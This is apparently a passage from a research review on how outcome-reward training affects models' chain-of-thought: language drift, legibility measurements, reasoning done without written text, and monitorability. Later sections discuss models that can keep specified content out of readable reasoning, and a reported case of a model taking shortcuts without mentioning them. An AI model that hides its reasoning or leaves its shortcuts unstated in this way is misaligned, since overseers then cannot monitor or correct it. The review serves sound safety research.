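Wen and colleagues found the clearest improvement on competition problems, which are hard to solve without reasoning. Yu and colleagues found declines mostly on tasks that a small model could learn to answer directly. When they trained the same model on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. That is a gain of 45 points in accuracy, so the 50-point threshold describes their 40 tasks and is not a general rule.

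Models also need to write out long calculations. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers in a single reply without written reasoning, while GPT-5 added 2,176 with it.

However, reasoning that a model needs isn't always valid. The DAPO model needed its reasoning for competition problems, but many of its right answers followed flawed chains. A model may also need some parts of a chain more than others. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a finding that models similar to OpenAI's o1 reached the correct answer in their first solution in over 92% of cases, although later solutions made up about 40% of the text. Like the harmless sign slip in the earlier example, an error in those later solutions doesn't lower the reward unless it leads the model to abandon a correct answer.

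## Language drift in unscored reasoning text

An outcome reward depends on the answer, not on how the model words its reasoning, so the wording can move away from ordinary language while the answers improve. This *language drift* can affect the form of the text or its meaning.

Sullivan and Koller quote examples of drift in form from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose reasoning contained fragments such as "Ear illusions." Drift in meaning is harder to notice. In their own example, a groomer charges $100 and gives a new customer a 30% discount. A small model trained with RLVR wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted $30 and correctly answered $70. Every sentence is grammatical, but the model used "the total cost of the dog" to mean the cost of the grooming.

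### How to measure drift

Sullivan and Koller define drift as a KL divergence. Let $x$ be a question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer, and let $P$ be the probabilities with which people would write each combination of reasoning and answer. The drift of a model $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Nobody can compute $P$, but the proofs only need it to be fixed.

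The order of the two distributions matters because the measure is much more sensitive to human text that the model has become unlikely to write than to strange text that the model adds. It becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything a person might write. But if a model writes exactly like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half, human text is half as likely as it should be, and the drift is only $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit.

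### What each kind of training permits

Sullivan and Koller first prove that outcome rewards set no upper limit on drift. They consider a hypothetical model that answers each question with the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be right, and they mix it with the original model. As the original's share shrinks, the expected reward never falls below its starting level, because the hypothetical model always gives the best answer. But ordinary human reasoning becomes less likely, and each tenfold drop in the original's share adds about 3.3 bits of drift, without limit.

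The imaginary model can write nonsense and still answer correctly because the proof allows a model to be any assignment of probabilities, with no limit on what it can work out silently. A real model that needs written steps to solve a problem has to write text that it can use itself, though nobody else has to be able to use it.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions, limits how far the model's reasoning can drift from human language. The examples contain reasoning as well as answers, and training penalizes the model for giving either a low probability. As long as this penalty never rises above its starting level, the model stays within a finite distance of the source of the examples. That source is a fixed distance from human language, so the total drift is limited too.

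The ceiling may be too high to matter in practice. It grows with the largest ratio between how often people write a text and how often the source of the examples produces it, and for some texts that ratio could be in the thousands. The proof also assumes that the source gives every possible text a nonzero probability. Sullivan and Koller compare the worst case for each method, and they acknowledge that a particular supervised run may drift further than a particular RLVR run on the same task.

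### Whether better answers require drift

Their third theorem has the most worrying implication. Any limit a developer sets on drift also limits the expected reward, and raising that limit always allows a higher expected reward.

The proof again relies on an ideal model that always gives the answer most likely to be right. Because people sometimes give answers this model never gives, its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of the ideal model into the best model within some finite drift limit raises that model's reward. The mixture must exceed the limit, since otherwise the original model would not have been the best one within it.

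This argument never mentions the reasoning. By the standard rule for splitting a KL divergence, the drift on one question is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z)\,\|\,\pi(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid z)\big)\Big],$$

where the first term concerns the reasoning text and the second concerns the answers that follow it. Infinite drift in the second term is enough for the proof.

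Take a question with two possible answers, which people get right 40% of the time whatever reasoning they write down. A model writes the same reasoning as people, with the same probabilities, but gets the answer right more often:

| Model's accuracy | Drift in the reasoning text | Drift in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 90% | 0 bits | 1.08 bits |
| 99% | 0 bits | 3.02 bits |
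| 99.9% | 0 bits | 5.01 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | Infinite |

At 99% accuracy, this model writes the same prose as before but has three times the drift of the model that writes gibberish half the time.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection and reply that, on a problem most people get wrong, human reasoning mostly leads to the wrong answer. They conclude that if a model keeps writing such reasoning but then gives the right answer, it must be interpreting the words differently, so their meaning has drifted.

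The reply is reasonable if the text clearly argues for the wrong answer. Even then, the text may have kept its ordinary meaning, and the model may have found the answer without using it. Yu and colleagues saw many such answers on tasks their model could solve without written reasoning.

But a model can also improve by writing good arguments more often. If people write a sound argument 40% of the time and a flawed one 60% of the time, a model that writes the sound one 99% of the time again has a drift of 3.02 bits. A person might have written any of its arguments, and the words keep their usual meaning. The definition counts being better at mathematics than people as drift. The theorem therefore rules out perfect answers from a model that stays statistically close to people, including in their mistakes, but it doesn't show that the reasoning must become harder to read.

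If people get a question right 95% of the time, a model can reach 99.9% with only 0.21 bits of drift. But Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how steeply reward falls as the limit on drift tightens, and their experiments do not test this.

### The cost of keeping to one language

DeepSeek accepted a slight loss of performance when it rewarded its model for keeping to one language. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a test on QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba that sometimes mixes English and Chinese. Restricting the model to Chinese on Chinese prompts lowered its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark by 5.6 percentage points, but raised it on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. The researchers concluded that the model was not switching languages at the best moments. When they let a separate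 program decide when to switch, accuracy improved across datasets.

The restriction was imposed on a finished model, which had never had to reason in Chinese alone. A model trained under the restriction might lose less.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that models mix languages more often on harder tasks and mainly in their reasoning, while their answers tend to stay in the language of the prompt. One would expect this pattern if training constrains the answer but not the reasoning. The mixing may not be drift in the full sense, though, since bilingual people also switch languages, as Sullivan and Koller note.

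### When drift is likely

A theorem about what training permits does not establish what training usually does. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, as Shenfeld and colleagues argued in *RL's Razor*, and this tendency would favour ordinary language.

Sullivan and Koller propose that whether the language drifts depends on the task. If the starting model can already solve the problems some of the time, training only has to make it use its existing methods more often, and the language stays much the same. If the model has to discover a new method, it may also pick up new ways of writing. There is some precedent in work they cite. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) trained simple language models to communicate in a game and found that the meanings of words shifted.

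To test their proposal, Sullivan and Koller trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained each model using DAPO, with a reward for the final answer, and separately using supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. They used five random seeds for each model and method, for 30 runs in total.

They couldn't measure distance from human language directly, so they measured legibility. They cut each chain at ten evenly spaced points and gave the text up to each cut to three other small models, without the question. These models had to guess which answer the chain was heading towards. A guess counted if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the chain, even if that answer was wrong.

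The table shows the difference between RLVR and supervised training, summed over the ten points. Negative numbers mean chains were less legible after RLVR.

| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after supervised training | Difference in legibility | Difference at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

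Qwen had the least to learn because it could often solve the problems before training. After solving one, however, it often kept inventing new questions, so the checker, which took the last answer in the text, marked the response wrong. On 41% of all the problems, its first answer was right but it went on to give others. RLVR raised its accuracy from 20% to 79%, and about two-thirds of that gain therefore came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at the start, and only their chains became less legible than those from supervised training. The difference in legibility was smaller for Gemma, possibly because its accuracy was low and groups of answers that are all wrong produce no update.

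The pattern fits the proposal, but it comes from one dataset and three models. Besides differing from the other two models in how novel the task was, Qwen was far more accurate. The reported comparison is also between two kinds of trained model, not between a model before and after RLVR, so the gap could arise partly because supervised training taught the models to write especially clear solutions.

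### Different runs, different habits

Sullivan and Koller then replaced the outside readers with the other four runs of the same model and training method. For Llama and Gemma, runs trained with RLVR were worse at following one another's reasoning than runs trained on written solutions, with differences of −0.17 and −0.09. Each run had apparently developed its own habits, which counts against using a copy trained on the same problems to monitor a model.

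Supervised runs all imitate the same solutions, which may explain part of the gap. This can't explain all of it, because Qwen's runs followed one another much better after RLVR than after supervised training (+0.56).

The sample chains are odd but understandable. In one Llama run, the problem was to find how many jewels someone has if she has 2 fewer than Aaron's 25, and the model wrote "2 - 25 = 23". The subtraction is backwards but the answer is right, so this is another error that an outcome reward cannot correct. In a Gemma run, the problem was to find how many friends Lily and Amy have in total if Lily has 50 and Amy has 20 more. The model wrote that Lily's total was 50 + 50 = 100, then added 20 to get the correct answer of 120. This works only if "Lily's total" includes 50 of Amy's 70 friends.

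The models did use this text. Replacing a chain with one of similar length from another question lowered the probability of the original answer by about 0.6 to 0.7 in the Llama runs trained with RLVR and by 0.3 to 0.5 in the Gemma runs. Reasoning can therefore still affect the answer after a reader can no longer follow it.

### Illegible passages in large models

Some frontier models write passages that people can't follow at all. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose (*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, 2025) found such passages within otherwise valid chains, and removing them considerably lowered accuracy. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that the text is still meaningful to the model. That may be right, but deleting a passage also shortens the chain and changes the context for everything after it, so the loss of accuracy alone doesn't prove that the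 passages carried information.

Passages like these seem to have been rare in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Coverage, which is close to coherence, meant that the text contained all the steps needed to reach the answer. They rated only the reasoning behind correct answers to hard questions, which the models probably needed to reason through.

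Five models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. No chain scored below 2 for legibility. The judge could recognise bad text, since encoding the chains or replacing words with nonsense lowered its legibility ratings to 50% or less.

High averages are compatible with Jose's finding. A chain with an occasional unintelligible phrase scores 3 out of 4, so DeepSeek-R1's average of 99.2% could mean that about one chain in thirty contained such phrases. The scale also doesn't measure validity, so a confused argument in plain English can get full marks.

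Legibility also depends on the reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether much weaker models could finish a problem when given partial chains from 12 models. They collected 84,396 chains on mathematics, science and logic, and compared the 12 models only on problems that all of them had solved.

More accurate models tended to write chains that helped the weak readers less (correlation −0.39), and controlling for length barely changed this. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness. Emmons and colleagues had rated its reasoning 99.7% legible, but its sentences may be clear to a strong reader while leaving out steps that a weak one needs.

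The trend has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate models and wrote the most helpful chains. The 12 models also differ in size, data and training method, so the correlation can't show that outcome rewards caused the omissions.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

Newer models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the same work.

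One test required the models to solve mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

Omitting reasoning is a different problem from drift, which can make written reasoning illegible. But omission makes drift easier, because each problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning weakens the pressure to keep its written reasoning sound.

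The main cause seems to lie outside the reward. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models with lower *perplexity*, meaning they predict ordinary text better, are also better at reasoning without text, and that some architecture changes add to the effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence for a strong correlation and notes that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times. Changing how credit is distributed over the tokens would not remove either cause.

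Reinforcement learning may matter more for *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning text should contain. A model with good control could write readable reasoning that hides what matters. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. In March, it had found that controllability fell quickly with more post-training, so the effect probably depends on the details of training. Recent models also showed better control in the AISI tests. According to 凤凰网科技, though, models still struggled to leave out specified content when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, and the tests covered only models that had been told to leave it out.

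### Training for informative reasoning

Developers may be able to reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage requires neither correct answers nor a monitor, so it avoids penalizing written reasoning the way Google did by mistake in 2026. Google's model then took more shortcuts without mentioning them. The extra stage improved monitoring in all three models tested. Their reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, in one case because of training that compressed the text.

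However, informative text is not necessarily legible. The reward is based on *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, regardless of language. If a model replaced every word with a private code word, its reasoning would carry just as much information about its output, but nobody could read it. The reward mainly preserves the link between reasoning and answer, so keeping the text in ordinary language may need a separate constraint, such as a KL penalty or DeepSeek's language reward.

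### Sparse and uniform credit

None of these studies compares drift under sparse credit with drift under uniform credit. Sullivan and Koller trained with DAPO, which uses uniform credit, and compared it only with supervised training. Their theorem on unlimited drift applies to both kinds of credit, because it requires only that the expected reward does not fall.

Sparse credit could either slow language drift or speed it up. Uniform credit reinforces every strange phrase in a correct answer, as in the geometry solution that contained scraps of Korean and the word "Daisy". Setting the advantage to zero on such phrases would remove that reinforcement, though gradient coupling could still change their probability. But a method that concentrates credit on high-entropy tokens could make the wording drift faster, because some of those tokens affect only how the next step is phrased.

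In the closest measurement, Ye and colleagues found that masked answer tokens stayed near the reference model, but those answers are too short to tell us much about thousands of words of reasoning. A better test would be to train the same model with credit on all tokens and with credit on a selected few, then apply Sullivan and Koller's legibility test to runs with equal accuracy. Each method would need several seeds because separate runs drift in different directions.
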